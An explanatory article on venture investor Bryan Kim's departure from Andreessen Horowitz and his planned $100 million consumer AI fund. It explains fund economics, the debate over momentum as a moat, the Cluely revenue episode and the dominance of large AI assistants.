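# Bryan Kim's departure from Andreessen Horowitz and his planned $100 million consumer AI fund

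## What was reported, and how a venture fund works

Bryan Kim is a venture capital investor who spent more than five years at Andreessen Horowitz, the Silicon Valley firm also known as a16z. He mostly backed consumer AI startups there, which make AI products for individuals rather than businesses. In April 2026 he announced that he was leaving. In August the Wall Street Journal reported that he planned to raise about $100 million for the first fund of a new firm, Mido Capital. The plan is a bet that small companies can build lasting businesses selling AI to the public when most people use AI through ChatGPT or a few other large platforms.

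As of early December 2026, the fund is still a plan, as far as the public record shows. No reports have surfaced of a named backer, a completed fundraising or a first investment.

### From the farewell to the fund

The technology site The Next Web (TNW) summarised the Journal's story on 7 August. Kim had announced his exit in April, and TNW's first sentence calls him a former partner, though its headline, *An a16z partner is leaving to raise $100m for consumer AI*, sounds as though he was leaving that week. In his farewell he thanked a16z's "consumer AI gang" and wrote that it was "simply time to build". The lines TNW quotes do not mention a fund.

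Others reported Kim's departure before August. F4 Fund keeps a database of news about investors, and by June it had an entry under a16z stating that Kim had left to launch an AI-focused fund. (The firm's own staff page, *Bryan Kim*, still listed him as a partner that month, so staff pages are a poor guide to when he left.) The newsletter Upstarts Media asked around about several people who had recently quit the firm, and reported in *Meet The DJing a16z Alum Who Raised $30M For New VC Firm* that Kim was staying with consumer and "prosumer" AI, meaning products that individuals buy for serious or professional work. In July, according to TNW, Kim filed formation papers in Delaware, where most American venture funds have their legal home. In August, the Journal reported the $100 million target and a remit of early-stage "consumer AI and other startups".

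Some of these claims are better supported than others. Filing papers in Delaware creates a legal entity and takes only a short form and a fee. The papers don't include how much money anyone has promised. The $100 million figure comes from the Journal, and TNW does not say who supplied it. Upstarts Media based the expectation that Kim would stick to consumer products on conversations with people it mostly did not name. Kim commented on his departure but not on the fund. His silence doesn't mean much, because most private funds in the United States rely on an exemption that forbids them to advertise while they are raising money, and managers usually keep quiet.

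A better sign of progress would be a Form D, the notice that a private fund sends to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. Innolope's *SIDIS CAPITAL LLC*, a page on an unrelated company's filing, explains that the form is due within 15 days of the first sale. For a fund, the first sale is roughly when the first backer is bound to invest. A general web search turns up no Form D for Mido, but only the SEC's own database could confirm whether one exists. Some funds also file late or use an exemption that requires no notice.

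Four months without news is weak evidence that anything has gone wrong. Worldbuild, the firm at the centre of the Upstarts Media article, had been operating and investing for a year before it announced its $30 million first fund. Kim is also among the new managers who find it easiest to raise money. *Chemistry, the Two-Year-Old Early-Stage Firm* (HedgeCo Insights, 2026) describes a market in which spinouts from famous firms raise money quickly while many other new managers struggle. Chemistry, whose three founders include a former a16z investor, Kristina Shen, raised $350 million for its first fund and $500 million for its second. A target of $100 million is therefore not outlandish for someone with Kim's background, though it is unknown whether he has reached it.

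### Kim's career and the firm he left

Kim began in investment banking at Credit Suisse, advising technology companies on mergers and raising capital. He was later a founding partner of Uncommon Projects, a small-company fund led by people with experience running businesses. According to a16z, at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, he built the growth and product operations teams, expanded the finance team from zero to more than 70 people and worked on the stock market listing. After Snap, he became chief financial officer of Bungalow, a home-rental startup, according to *Bryan Kim*, his speaker page for the Slush conference.

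The firm he then joined is one of the largest in venture capital. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz launched it in July 2009 with $300 million, according to Wikipedia's article *Andreessen Horowitz*. It had fewer than 30 employees when the investor Connie Chan arrived and more than 500 across six offices when she wrote her farewell, according to Chan (2024), *A Personal Update*. It invests in companies at every stage and in fields from biotech to defence. a16z's *About Us* gives the total for its latest big fundraising round as just over $15 billion, which the firm estimates was more than 18% of all venture money allocated in the United States in 2025. Of that, $1.7 billion was for apps, seventeen times Kim's reported target. a16z's *The Machine Age Fund* also announces $1.1 billion for computing hardware. Estimates of the firm's total size differ. The Wikipedia article gives $46 billion under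 management in July 2025, while Inside/VC's *Andreessen raises 15b in biggest fundraise ever* gives more than $90 billion after the $15 billion raise. The new money explains only about a third of that gap, so either the two figures measure different things or the firm's existing stakes had risen greatly in value.

Kim has not publicly explained in detail why he left Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) to start a firm a tiny fraction of its size. Several investors whom Upstarts Media asked about such moves said anonymously that they wanted to write cheques faster, with less internal politics, and to own more of the profit. Sumeet Singh, who founded Worldbuild after leaving a16z, often had to win over two or three teams before he could make an investment there. It is also harder to get a firm excited about a small cheque when it is writing others for hundreds of millions of dollars. "You will never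 be poor at a16z," one former colleague of Singh's said, but real dynastic wealth was harder to come by.

### How a venture fund makes money

A venture fund is a pool of money that buys stakes in young private companies and usually lasts about ten years. Most of the money comes from limited partners, or LPs, outside backers who have no say in which companies the fund buys into. Typical LPs are pension funds, university endowments and rich individuals. Worldbuild's LPs include a university endowment, several larger venture firms and Ben Casnocha, a venture investor. The general partner, or GP, is the person or firm that runs the fund and chooses its investments. Kim, or a company he heads, would be the GP of Mido's fund.

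LPs sign a commitment, and the GP calls in the cash in stages as it finds companies, mostly in the first three to five years. The GP spends the rest of the fund's life supporting those companies and waiting for returns. A "close" is when LPs have signed their commitments. Many GPs hold a first close well short of their target and start investing while they raise the rest, which is another reason to distinguish "plans to raise" from "raised".

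The GP earns a yearly management fee and a share of the profit, called the carry. The fee is often about 2% of the fund and pays for salaries, travel and lawyers whether or not the investments do well. The carry is often 20%, and the GP normally receives it only after LPs have their original money back. If a fund takes in $50 million and eventually pays out $150 million, the profit is $100 million, so with a 20% carry the GP keeps $20 million and the LPs get $130 million. In a big firm, many partners divide that $20 million. A GP working alone keeps most of it, which is what Upstarts Media's sources meant by owning more of the upside.

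The companies also raise money in stages. A seed round is typically the first from professional investors, when a company may have little more than a few founders and a prototype. The Series A comes once the product shows some sign of working, and the Series B pays for expansion. Later rounds are called Series C, Series D and so on. "Early-stage" usually means seed and Series A, but the boundary is loose and getting looser because AI startups can raise very large sums soon after they are founded.

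In each round, the company sells new shares, and it has to agree with the investors on what the company is worth. The pre-money valuation is that value just before the new money arrives, and the post-money valuation is the pre-money valuation plus the new money. If a startup has a pre-money valuation of $8 million and a fund invests $2 million, the post-money valuation is $10 million and the fund owns 2/10, or 20%.

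It won't own 20% for long. Each later round issues more shares, and the fund's percentage shrinks. This is dilution. If the Series A investors buy 20% of the company, everyone who was there before keeps 80% of what they had, and the same logic applies to every round after that. With later rounds that sell 20%, 15% and 10%, the seed investor ends up with

0.20 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.1224,

or about 12%. A fund can hold its percentage steady by buying shares in the later rounds, but that takes cash, at much higher prices, which a small fund may not have.

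A diluted stake can still make the fund a large profit if the company grows. If another company eventually buys this one for $500 million, the seed fund's 12.24% brings in $61.2 million on a $2 million investment. A sale like this, or a stock market listing, is called an exit because it lets investors turn their shares into cash. Before an exit, the fund's gain is only on paper, and LPs can't spend it. A startup's latest valuation is based on the price that one group of investors paid for a small share of the company. This matters for judging any investor whose best-known company is still private, as is Kim's, the synthetic voice company ElevenLabs.

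Most startups never get near an exit of that size, but a fund can withstand that. A hypothetical $50 million fund pays $10 million in fees over its life and invests the remaining $40 million in twenty companies, $2 million each. The winner is the company from the example above.

| Outcome | Companies | Money in | Money back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails completely | 10 | $20m | $0 |
| Returns the investment | 6 | $12m | $12m |
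| Returns three times the investment | 3 | $6m | $18m |
| Sells for $500m | 1 | $2m | $61.2m |
| Total | 20 | $40m | $91.2m |

Half the companies failed, but the fund still did respectably. It made a profit of $41.2 million on the $50 million that LPs put in, and they get back about $83 million after a 20% carry. One of the twenty companies produced two-thirds of the proceeds. If it had also failed, the fund would have returned $30 million and the LPs would have lost 40% of their investment.

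Returns are lopsided because a fund can lose at most what it puts into a company, while its potential gain has no limit. A GP who rescued all ten failures, so that each returned its $2 million, but missed the one winner would have brought back just $50 million. Finding the very good company therefore matters far more than avoiding bad ones. The winner in the table is what investors call a "fund returner", a company whose exit alone pays back the entire fund. According to HedgeCo Insights, Shen told Fortune that Chemistry no longer decides what counts as early-stage by a startup's funding round alone, and now asks whether the company could return the whole fund. Chemistry's new fund will hold about 30 companies, with cheques of $5 million to $30 million.

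This makes a young fund very hard for an outsider to judge. The winning investment may take most of a decade to become apparent, and until then a good fund can look much like a poor one.

### What counts as consumer AI

Consumer AI here means AI products sold to or used by individuals rather than organisations. Examples include ChatGPT on someone's own phone, the video-making app Captions, and a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI. The same underlying model in a bank's customer-service system doesn't count, even though the bank's customers talk to it, because the bank is the buyer.

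The boundaries of consumer AI are unclear, especially around the companies Kim likes. ElevenLabs sells voices to hobbyists and large businesses, and a16z lists it under consumer AI, in a theme the firm calls productivity. Partiful, which the firm also lists among Kim's consumer AI investments, is an app for sending party invitations, and one could describe it without mentioning AI. The "prosumer" label covers much of the overlap between consumers and businesses. A freelance designer who pays for an image generator herself counts as a consumer in some data sets and as a small business in others.

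Estimates of the market's size depend on who defines consumer AI. TNW cites figures from the data firm PitchBook that class roughly 12% of about 26,000 AI and machine-learning companies as consumer-facing, or some 3,100. TNW also reports that investors put $17.5 billion into consumer AI startups in 2025, excluding OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which train their own leading models. That was only 3.6% more than the year before, during a general boom in AI investment. Kim would be raising money for a part of the market where other investors had barely increased their spending.

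## The case for backing small consumer AI companies

Investors like to see a moat, a lasting advantage that stops rivals from taking a company's customers, before they put money in. Most small consumer AI companies don't have one. Kim (2025) admitted this in *In Consumer AI, Momentum Is the Moat* while he was still at a16z, and he based his case for investing on it.

### Speed first, moats later

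Many of these startups rent their models from AI labs, the companies that train leading general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The labs improve those models every few weeks. A feature that took a startup months to build can turn up for free in the next model, and a rival can rent the same model and copy whatever is left. Under those conditions, Kim argued, slow and careful planning makes little sense, and the winner is often "whoever builds first, iterates fastest, and distributes best". (Distribution means getting a product in front of people.)

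On this view, releasing products quickly helps a startup keep doing so. When it releases something striking, people talk about it, and some of them sign up and pay. The attention also makes it easier to hire good engineers, who get the next release out sooner and give people something new to talk about. Kim compares this to a flock of pigeons flung into the sky. Most flap for a while and sink, a few break through the clouds, and even those have to keep flapping harder than the rest.

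In an interview that summer, Sourcery's *Bryan Kim, Partner at a16z, Reveals Why He Invested $15M Into Cluely*, he added that shipping 20% more each week "isn't linear, it compounds". Taken literally, that would mean a team releases about 13,000 times as much at the end of a year as at the start, so it's best to treat it as a figure of speech. A small early lead can grow if each release makes the next one easier by bringing in money and good staff. Otherwise, a rival who starts six months later with a better model may catch up.

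Getting noticed is hard when so many AI products launch at once. Kim thinks paid advertising and search-engine placement still bring in users, but rarely ones who stay. Most of his essay therefore describes more unusual methods, though he says he has no playbook.

Many of the tactics small AI companies use to get attention are stunts. ElevenLabs ran a worldwide hackathon (a contest to build something quickly), and a demo spread across social media in which one AI voice agent detected that it was talking to another. Lovable, which builds websites from written instructions, livestreamed a race between a professional designer and an amateur using its product. Its competitor Bolt announced a hackathon for people who aren't developers, with a $1 million prize, and Genspark offered $10,000 to users who found creative ways to break its assistant. Startups also launch together to share audiences,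 as Captions did with Runway, ElevenLabs and Hedra. Manus, a Chinese startup, posted a four-minute video of its assistant at work that drew more than half a million views. Other companies give early access to people specialists respect, hire someone who builds odd demos as head of growth, or publish their revenue and user numbers as they go.

Kim named Perplexity, Lovable, Replit and ElevenLabs as companies that were pulling ahead of their competitors. He had backed ElevenLabs. His evidence is mostly about attention and includes almost nothing on how many viewers were still customers a few months later. Large companies also use the methods he describes. One of his examples of early access is a pair of filmmakers whose videos helped show off Veo 3, a Google model.

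The essay marked a change of emphasis for Kim. In March 2023 he had written for a16z that no amount of marketing money can fix a product, and he treated retention, the share of users who keep coming back, as the best guide to whether a social app would last. In 2024 he published seven ways for AI companies to improve retention. By the time he spoke to Sourcery, he thought the lessons of the internet and mobile eras applied "a little differently" for now. He denied saying that retention doesn't matter, and he still looked at revenue retention, along with growth and shipping speed.

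By March 2026, shortly before he announced that he was leaving a16z, Kim was questioning whether retention was a meaningful measure. "When agents start to use products, what does retention even mean?" he asked in a podcast interview with Forbes Israel. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf. If the agent picks the tool for each job, it matters much less which apps its owner habitually opens. Kim argued that people have agents because they want results, so a company that repeatedly delivers results, at a margin that suits both sides, is a good business. He was also relaxed about products that are still "kind of wobbly". In June, after leaving, he told the Hilbert Space podcast that the core issue was whether founders understand why people use their product at all, which sounds similar to his view in 2023.

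### Why a small company might have room

Kim's argument is about which startups win. The optimists need further claims to explain why any startup should beat OpenAI.

One argument for backing small consumer AI companies is that AI makes companies cheaper to build. Ben Savage of Clocktower Ventures told Fortune (2025) that startups were reaching real revenue with far fewer staff than before. Another investor in the article, Tidswell-Norrish of OPUS, predicted that within five years many founders would raise enough money in a single round to become profitable.

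That would suit a small fund very well. In the earlier example, three later rounds cut a seed investor's 20% stake to about 12%, worth $61.2 million in a $500 million sale. If the company instead sold 20% of itself in a single later round, the investor would keep 16% and receive $80 million from the same sale.

But cheaper development helps every company. Peter Walker of Carta, which makes software for tracking who owns shares in startups, told Fortune that "tons of companies will be doing the same thing" and that they'd need money for marketing to stand out. The money saved on engineers could go to advertising, which Kim thinks works badly.

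Optimists also think people will now pay prices once almost unknown in consumer software. VC Cafe (2026), an investor's blog, links this to computing costs. Startups pay for computing every time an AI product answers, so they tend to charge early, which helps them learn what people value and reduces their need for outside money. Kim, a former chief financial officer, told Sourcery that the accounts of some of his companies already looked like those of a listed company.

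The boldest claim is that the labs can't build every good product, even though they own the best models. Elman (2026) makes a version of this claim in *The World-Building Doors Are Open, Again*. Josh Elman, who worked on Facebook, LinkedIn, Twitter and Robinhood as they grew, tried an AI agent called OpenClaw earlier in 2026 and decided that the models matter less than the "harnesses, loops, and context" around them. A harness is the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, and context is the information the model has, such as a user's files and past requests. A small company can build these things while renting somebody else's model. Elman expects the cost of using a model to fall because of open models, which anyone can download and run, and models small enough to run on a phone.

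Consumer startups seemed dead for some years, which he attributes to Instagram and the iPhone already doing what people wanted. He thinks that children who grew up on Roblox and Minecraft will want to make and customise their own software, and that AI now lets them.

It's harder to say where the labs will leave gaps. In The a16z Show's *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (2026), a16z partners described the big assistants as diverging, with ChatGPT moving towards consumer marketplaces, Claude towards prosumer tools and Gemini towards creative work. This could mean that no lab covers everything, but Kim has done much of his investing in prosumer and creative tools, so Anthropic and Google are now competing in his part of the market. Kim knew about the danger; in a year-end discussion that a16z (2025) published, he and three colleagues talked about why consumer AI seemed to be heading towards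 "winner-take-most".

Elman announced in his essay that he was joining a16z as a partner, two months after Kim announced his exit. He doesn't mention Kim, and there's no public evidence that Elman is his direct replacement. But Elman wants to meet founders with "early sparks of traction", and on the same day Elman and Acharya (2026) discussed how AI might open up new consumer products in *What's Next for Consumer AI?* Kim's old firm is still making the kind of investment he wants to make on his own. It has far more money and will compete with him for many of the same founders.

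Kim's opportunity may be in writing smaller cheques. He told Sourcery that a16z needs to own a certain share of a company and to believe that the company can become very large. A founder who wants $2 million may find that the deal only works for the firm at $5 million. A $100 million fund can invest just the $2 million, but it can't offer a staff of hundreds or easily invest another $50 million when the company starts growing quickly.

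### The argument over momentum

Kim also put his thesis much more bluntly in a social media post. Reaching $2 million of ARR in three months used to be impressive, he wrote, and "now we expect it within ten days". ARR, or annual recurring revenue, is usually one month's subscription revenue multiplied by twelve. To reach $2 million, a startup needs about $167,000 a month, or some 8,300 people paying $20 each. A good burst of publicity can bring in that many subscribers, but multiplying by twelve assumes that they, or others like them, will still be paying in a year.

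*Momentum != Moat*, an essay in the newsletter Investing 101, is a long reply to that post. It argues that fast growth is closer to an "anti-moat", because every startup that publishes a spectacular revenue chart attracts copycats and investors eager to fund them. Its main example is AI coding tools. Cursor reached $1 billion in annual recurring revenue and several rivals passed $100 million, but they were paying heavily for computing, mostly to Anthropic, and had to spend more on sales and marketing to compete with one another.

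Revenue that grows quickly can also fall quickly. OpenSea, a marketplace for the digital collectibles known as NFTs, took in $122 million a month at its peak in 2021, and investors valued it at $13.3 billion. Its revenue later ran at about $365 million a year, a quarter of the peak rate. OpenSea may still be a decent business, but the people who invested at $13.3 billion did badly. It is an imperfect comparison for a video-editing tool, which doesn't depend on a speculative craze as OpenSea did. But it shows that an investor can be right that people want a product and still pay far too much for the company.

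The author also criticizes giant funds because a firm with billions to invest needs companies worth tens of billions, so it pushes founders to grow faster than most businesses can sustain. Wealthfront, an online investment manager, took 17 years to reach $308 million in revenue and $123 million in profit. Most people would call that a success, but momentum investors would have passed on it. This criticism may help Kim's new plan, because a small fund can make good money from a company too small to interest a16z. He loses that advantage if he keeps the ten-day standard.

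Slow Ventures, another venture firm, objects in its newsletter, Snail Mail, that many AI startups are growing fast but lack momentum because their software doesn't do a job that somebody badly needs done. The newsletter gives one good reason for their rapid growth, which is that customers will pay more for finished work than for access to a tool. It also gives some bad ones, including "razor-thin or non-existent margins" and dubious numbers.

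This contradicts what Kim said about his companies' accounts, but both could be right, because Kim was describing a few winners whose books he had seen, while Slow Ventures was describing a much larger group. Still, Kim was not neutral about his own investments, and private companies don't publish accounts that would let anyone check his claims.

VC Cafe's *Consumer AI Is Back. Retention Will Decide Who Wins* comes closer to Kim's position. In discussing games, it agrees that distribution becomes the hard part when AI makes products easy to build. But it still asks whether players come back and whether each new group stays longer than the last.

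Alex Immerman, another a16z partner, made the most useful correction in a reply that both newsletters quote, writing that momentum "isn't the moat; it's the boat". Momentum helps a startup reach a position where it can build lasting defenses, and Immerman thinks those defenses are the same as ever. Customers may find it a nuisance to switch, as they would if an assistant held years of their notes. The product may get better as more people join, as a party-invitation app does. Scale, a trusted brand and data that nobody else has can also protect a company.

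Kim seems to agree with most of this. He told Sourcery that early momentum gives a startup "the right to fight another day", which matches the boat in Immerman's metaphor but leaves out the island. So a16z is claiming less than Kim's title suggests. Its claim is that momentum gives a startup a chance to build a moat, and that without momentum the startup will probably die first. Nobody in this argument has measured how often startups with momentum go on to build one.

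### What would count as being wrong

Neither side has set a formal test, but their arguments imply some. Kim is wrong if early speed doesn't predict who ends up ahead. One test would rank the startups in each category by first-year growth and check their positions again in the third year. His thesis would fail if most of the early leaders had lost their place to slower rivals or to the labs. The dates and the measure would need to be fixed in advance. Otherwise, a defender could dismiss any counterexample by saying the company had lost its momentum.

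Immerman's version could fail even if Kim's passed, because the fast companies might stay ahead for years only by continuing to move fast, without ever becoming hard for customers to leave. Investing 101 counts even a surviving company against momentum investing if its backers paid a price that assumed the early growth would continue.

The critics would be wrong if most of the fastest starters still had their customers and earned healthy margins several years later. The four companies Kim named in June 2025 are obvious ones to check, though he picked them because they were already doing well.

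One big winner can earn back the money for a whole fund, so Kim could be wrong about most fast starters and still do well. Relying on momentum is riskier for founders, who each have only one company.

### Cluely

Kim rested his argument most publicly on Cluely. Columbia University suspended Cluely co-founder Roy Lee in March 2025 over a tool that fed people answers during technical job interviews. A month later, he and two co-founders launched Cluely with the slogan "cheat on everything". The desktop assistant listens to a conversation and shows its user prompts that the other people on the call can't see. 404 Media described a launch video in which Lee bumbles through a date while a display coaches him on how to talk to the woman. "If we win, nobody will think this is cheating," Lee told the site. Morris (2025), in *Columbia student, who was suspended over his AI job interview cheating tool*,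 reported a seed round of $5.3 million that same week.

Lee wasn't looking for more money when Kim got in touch, and he declined to meet. Kim offered to talk without discussing investment, and they kept talking as revenue grew and businesses took an interest. In June, a16z led a $15 million round in Cluely. The firm's publicity presented Cluely as a prime example of the thesis. Kim, Torenberg and Lee (2025), in *Building Cluely*, promised to explain "why virality is Cluely's moat", two weeks after Kim had written that consumer AI had no moats.

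The investment made sense by Kim's criteria. Cluely had drawn enormous attention for a two-month-old company, and the new money would pay for marketing, hiring and a bigger free version. When Sourcery asked whether the spending worried him, Kim answered that the product had a good margin and that Lee had "said a couple of times he's profitable".

Then came the numbers. That summer Lee told a TechCrunch reporter that Cluely's ARR had doubled in a week to $7 million. Two investors brought up the claim when Fortune (2025) looked into how startups calculate ARR, and one complained of the pressure on startups to get "from zero to $100 million in X days". In early March 2026 Lee took it back. TelecomLive's *Silicon Valley's hottest AI metric is also its least trusted*, which reposts the opening of a Bloomberg report, has his explanation: he got "a random cold call from some woman" and "told her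 some BS". According to Development Corporate, a consultancy's blog, even that was misleading, since his own PR team had arranged the interview. The blog also gives the breakdown that Lee posted:

| Cluely, summer 2025 | ARR | Run rate |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | $2.7m | $3.8m |
| Businesses | $2.5m | $2.5m |
| Total | $5.2m | $6.3m |

Lee's $7 million was 35% too high by the first column and 11% too high by the second. A run rate is the looser measure because it usually scales up all recent revenue, including payments that may never recur. The notes to Product Growth's podcast interview with Lee, *This $20M AI Founder Is Challenging Elon and Sam Altman*, give another figure, $6 million of ARR. Claw Times, summarising Bloomberg's report, attributes the problem to the lack of an agreed definition of "recurring". One investor, speaking to Fortune, called much of what startups report "vibe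 revenue".

The true figure was still remarkable for a company a few months old, and well above the $2 million in Kim's post. Lee also made the false claim after a16z had invested, so it can't have persuaded Kim to invest. But it does weaken the case for choosing companies by how fast their revenue grows. If investors do that, and admire founders who publish their numbers as they go, founders have a strong reason to exaggerate, and outsiders can't easily catch them. Cluely is also weaker evidence about consumers because nearly half of its ARR came from businesses.

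The product struggled to match its publicity. A writer for The Verge tried it at launch and reported that it hadn't helped her cheat on anything. By November 2025, Lee was hinting to TechCrunch that viral hype wasn't enough. Cluely dropped the cheating pitch, moved from San Francisco to New York and now sells a fairly conventional meeting assistant, competing with Microsoft, Zoom and others. The company was still active in mid-2026, according to Gong's *Cluely AI 2026 Review Highlights Critical Flaws*, an online tracker of news about Cluely. The tracker lists a review that found the assistant slow and inaccurate in live interviews, and a video of a staff trip to South Korea that had drawn 1,537 views.

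Immerman's boat metaphor fits Cluely better than Kim's moat metaphor. Publicity got Cluely $20 million and time to find a more ordinary business, but that publicity has mostly faded, and nothing yet appears to stop customers from switching to another meeting assistant. That could change, and a16z's stake could still pay off. There seems to be no reliable public revenue figure for Cluely from after the summer of 2025.

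## The case that large AI companies will take most of the consumer market

Cluely began as a tool for cheating and ended up selling a meeting assistant that competed with Microsoft and Zoom. Sceptics expect many small consumer AI companies to end up in a similar position, charging for something people can get from a product they already use. Alexa von Tobel, who founded the early-stage firm Inspired Capital, said in a sponsored article for The Information that a startup should avoid building anything Google or Microsoft could wipe out overnight with a "halfway-decent version" of their own.

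As a startup investor, Von Tobel doesn't think all startups will fail. She looks for companies that would be hard to copy, such as BrightAI, which puts chips on water pipes and telephone poles. Most consumer apps have no similar protection against being copied.

### How big the assistants are

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. By early December it had more than 1.2 billion, over 100 million of them paying, according to Bloomberg figures that the Chinese technology site DoNews relayed in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025 but was about seven months late, according to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*. Growth then picked up, and in November Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, said ChatGPT had gained 200 million weekly users in two months, according to IT之家's *OpenAI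 ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

Google isn't far behind. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that the Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2025 to more than a billion a year later. AI Mode, a chatbot inside Google's search engine, also has over a billion monthly users, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*.

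| Service | Users | Date |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | over 1.2 billion a week | December 2026 |
| Gemini app | over 1 billion a month | October 2026 |
| AI Mode in Google Search | over 1 billion a month | July 2026 |
| Grok app | 38 million a month | December 2025 |
| Meta AI app | 26.6 million a month | December 2025 |

The first three figures come from the companies. The last two are a year old and come from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower. Monthly user figures are higher than weekly ones because someone who opens Gemini once in October counts as a user for the whole month. ChatGPT's lead is therefore larger than it looks here.

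The phrase "winner take most" comes from a16z's review of 2025. Moore and Moore (2025), in *State of Consumer AI 2025*, found that for most of that year fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users even visited another big provider. Only 9% of consumers paid for more than one of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Cursor. Both writers also took part in Kim's year-end discussion of the trend, The a16z Show's *Where Does Consumer AI Stand at the End of 2025?*

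They were talking about general assistants, and their prediction has only partly held up. By January 2026 about 20% of ChatGPT's web users also used Gemini every week, according to an a16z figure repeated in ai-productivity's *a16z's March 2026 AI App Rankings*. Rijo cites estimates from the measurement firm Comscore of how Americans divided their prompts among seven assistants. ChatGPT's share fell from 70% in January to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore didn't publish its panel sizes or margins of error, but noise is unlikely to explain a 20-point fall.

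One company may not take most of the market, but much of the share ChatGPT lost went to Google rather than to small startups. The sceptics' argument is just as strong if three large companies take most of the market as if one does.

### What a16z's ranking counts

Both sides rely on a16z's list of the top 100 consumer AI apps, first published in September 2023. Half the list is websites, ranked by Similarweb's estimates of monthly visits, and half is mobile apps, ranked by Sensor Tower's estimates of monthly active users. Generative AI has to be central to the product, but since March 2026 the firm has also included older software that now depends on it, such as Canva and Notion.

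In the latest edition, from October 2026, a16z counted 11 products appearing for the first time, the fewest yet. The March edition had 17, according to smarttoolbox-ai's *The a16z Consumer AI Report Is Out* (2026). In August 2025 a16z counted 25, with 11 on the web and 14 on mobile. This looks like a market closing to newcomers. The rules have changed between editions, but the latest change makes the low number more striking because it opened places that newcomers could have taken. In October a16z began to exclude products designed mainly for sexual content, which would otherwise have filled more than a fifth of the web list, and those places went mostly to products it had ranked before.

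APPSO's *95%的人不愿为AI付费，1%的超级玩家养活AI圈* (2026) points out that counts of visits and monthly users leave out work done in desktop programs or with AI built into older software. They also give the same weight to someone who asks one question as to someone who works in an app all day. A product's web address can affect its visit count too. Four Google products joined the August 2025 list partly because Google had moved them to separate domains, where Similarweb could count them.

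The traffic lists also don't show which companies make money. In October's edition, a16z added a third list based on YipitData's data on American consumers' card spending. 赵's Chinese account of the ranking, *a16z深度报告*, reports that 29 of the top 50 companies by spending appear on neither traffic list. Only seven companies made all three lists: ChatGPT, Claude, Suno, Perplexity, Photoroom, Canva and Notion.

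The new list is better news for startups than the old ones, but it covers only the United States, and its ranks don't show how far tenth place is behind first. It also comes from a firm that invests in consumer AI and wants founders to get in touch.

### Features that used to be companies

An assistant like ChatGPT can replace a smaller app without doing the app's job better. ChatGPT's users already have an account and know how to use it. When OpenAI adds a feature, they can try it at once, often for free, and the assistant may already have the files or past conversations it needs. A startup has to persuade the same people to find and learn another app, and perhaps pay for a second subscription. According to 赵, only 13% of people who pay for one AI product pay for another.

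A successful startup's growth also shows every AI lab which feature to build next, and the labs lose nothing on the startups that fail. Even if the labs take a few years to build the feature, the startup's investors lose out, because a venture fund usually needs a company to keep growing for much longer before it can sell its stake.

Image generation is the clearest example. Seven of the nine creative tools on a16z's first web list were image generators, and by March 2026 only three were left, according to smarttoolbox-ai's account of a16z's count. In between, the large AI companies built image generation into their assistants. OpenAI put a much better image model into ChatGPT in March 2025 and gained a million users an hour at the peak. Google's Nano Banana made 200 million images in its first week and brought 10 million new people to Gemini. ChatGPT now produces 1.5 billion images a week,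 according to DoNews' *ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿，搜索量达谷歌五分之一*.

The Decoder concluded in March that Midjourney and other standalone creative tools were losing much of their relevance. Midjourney still appears on a16z's October list of companies by consumer spending. The most likely explanation is that casual users left for free alternatives, while people who care how their pictures look stayed. That could be a good business for Midjourney's owners, but an early investor would have hoped for the whole market for AI pictures.

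Similar contests are now starting in many other categories. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together launched 127 products and features in six months of 2026, by a16z's count. Anthropic and Google mostly kept to prosumer and creative tools, but OpenAI targeted almost every category, including images, health, personal finance and job hunting. Founders choosing a category in 2026 can't assume the labs will stay out of it.

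Large companies besides the labs are doing this too. Canva and Notion are now among the ten most visited sites on the web list. In March, a16z reported that the share of Notion's paying customers who also pay for AI had risen from 20% to over 50% in a year. So a startup that makes an AI notebook must compete with both ChatGPT and the notebook app people already use.

### Free at the point of use

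Computing costs push small companies to charge users early, but large companies can cover those costs with revenue from their other businesses. Advertising provides 73.2% of Alphabet's revenue, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that Google will get its AI search features right before it tries to make money from them, as Rijo reports. Alphabet's shared AI research costs were $7.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 77 times the $100 million that Kim hopes to raise.

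Free assistants from large AI companies limit what other companies can charge. If a startup charges $10 a month, its product has to be worth at least $10 a month more to users than a free assistant, and it has to keep that advantage as the free assistant improves. The startup can't simply offer its product for free, because each new user would add to its computing bill.

OpenAI doesn't have a search business to fund it, so it is building an advertising business. It began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August they were bringing in $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI figures that 赵 cites. That was very fast growth for six months, but it amounts to only about $1 a year for each of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users at the time, compared with $240 a year from a subscriber on a $20 monthly plan. Revenue per viewer would be higher if many of those users saw no ads, and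 OpenAI has plenty of room to show more. So far, though, ads can have covered only a small part of the cost of free use.

Free access is also limited. On 9 October Google restricted free Gemini accounts to Flash-Lite, the most basic of the three models previously available to them, according to Rijo. Four days later it released Gemini 4 Argon to consumers only on paid plans. If the labs keep their best models for subscribers, startups will compete with free products that are often second-rate.

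People who use AI for work also seem less sensitive to price. Anthropic overtook Google in American consumer subscriptions earlier in 2026 without relying on ads, and 7.3% of Claude's paying consumers chose a plan that starts at $100 a month. The free tiers probably do the most damage to apps for occasional use, where people are satisfied with an adequate product.

### Already on the phone

Google, Apple and Meta can put an assistant in front of people who weren't looking for one, because they own the search engine, phone operating systems and messaging apps those people already use. At the end of 2025, only about 2% of Google Search's weekly users were interacting with Google's AI Mode, according to YipitData's estimate in Moore and Moore's review. In July 2026, Google reported that AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users, though the two measures aren't comparable. No startup can get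 a billion people to try a product by adding it to a page they already visit.

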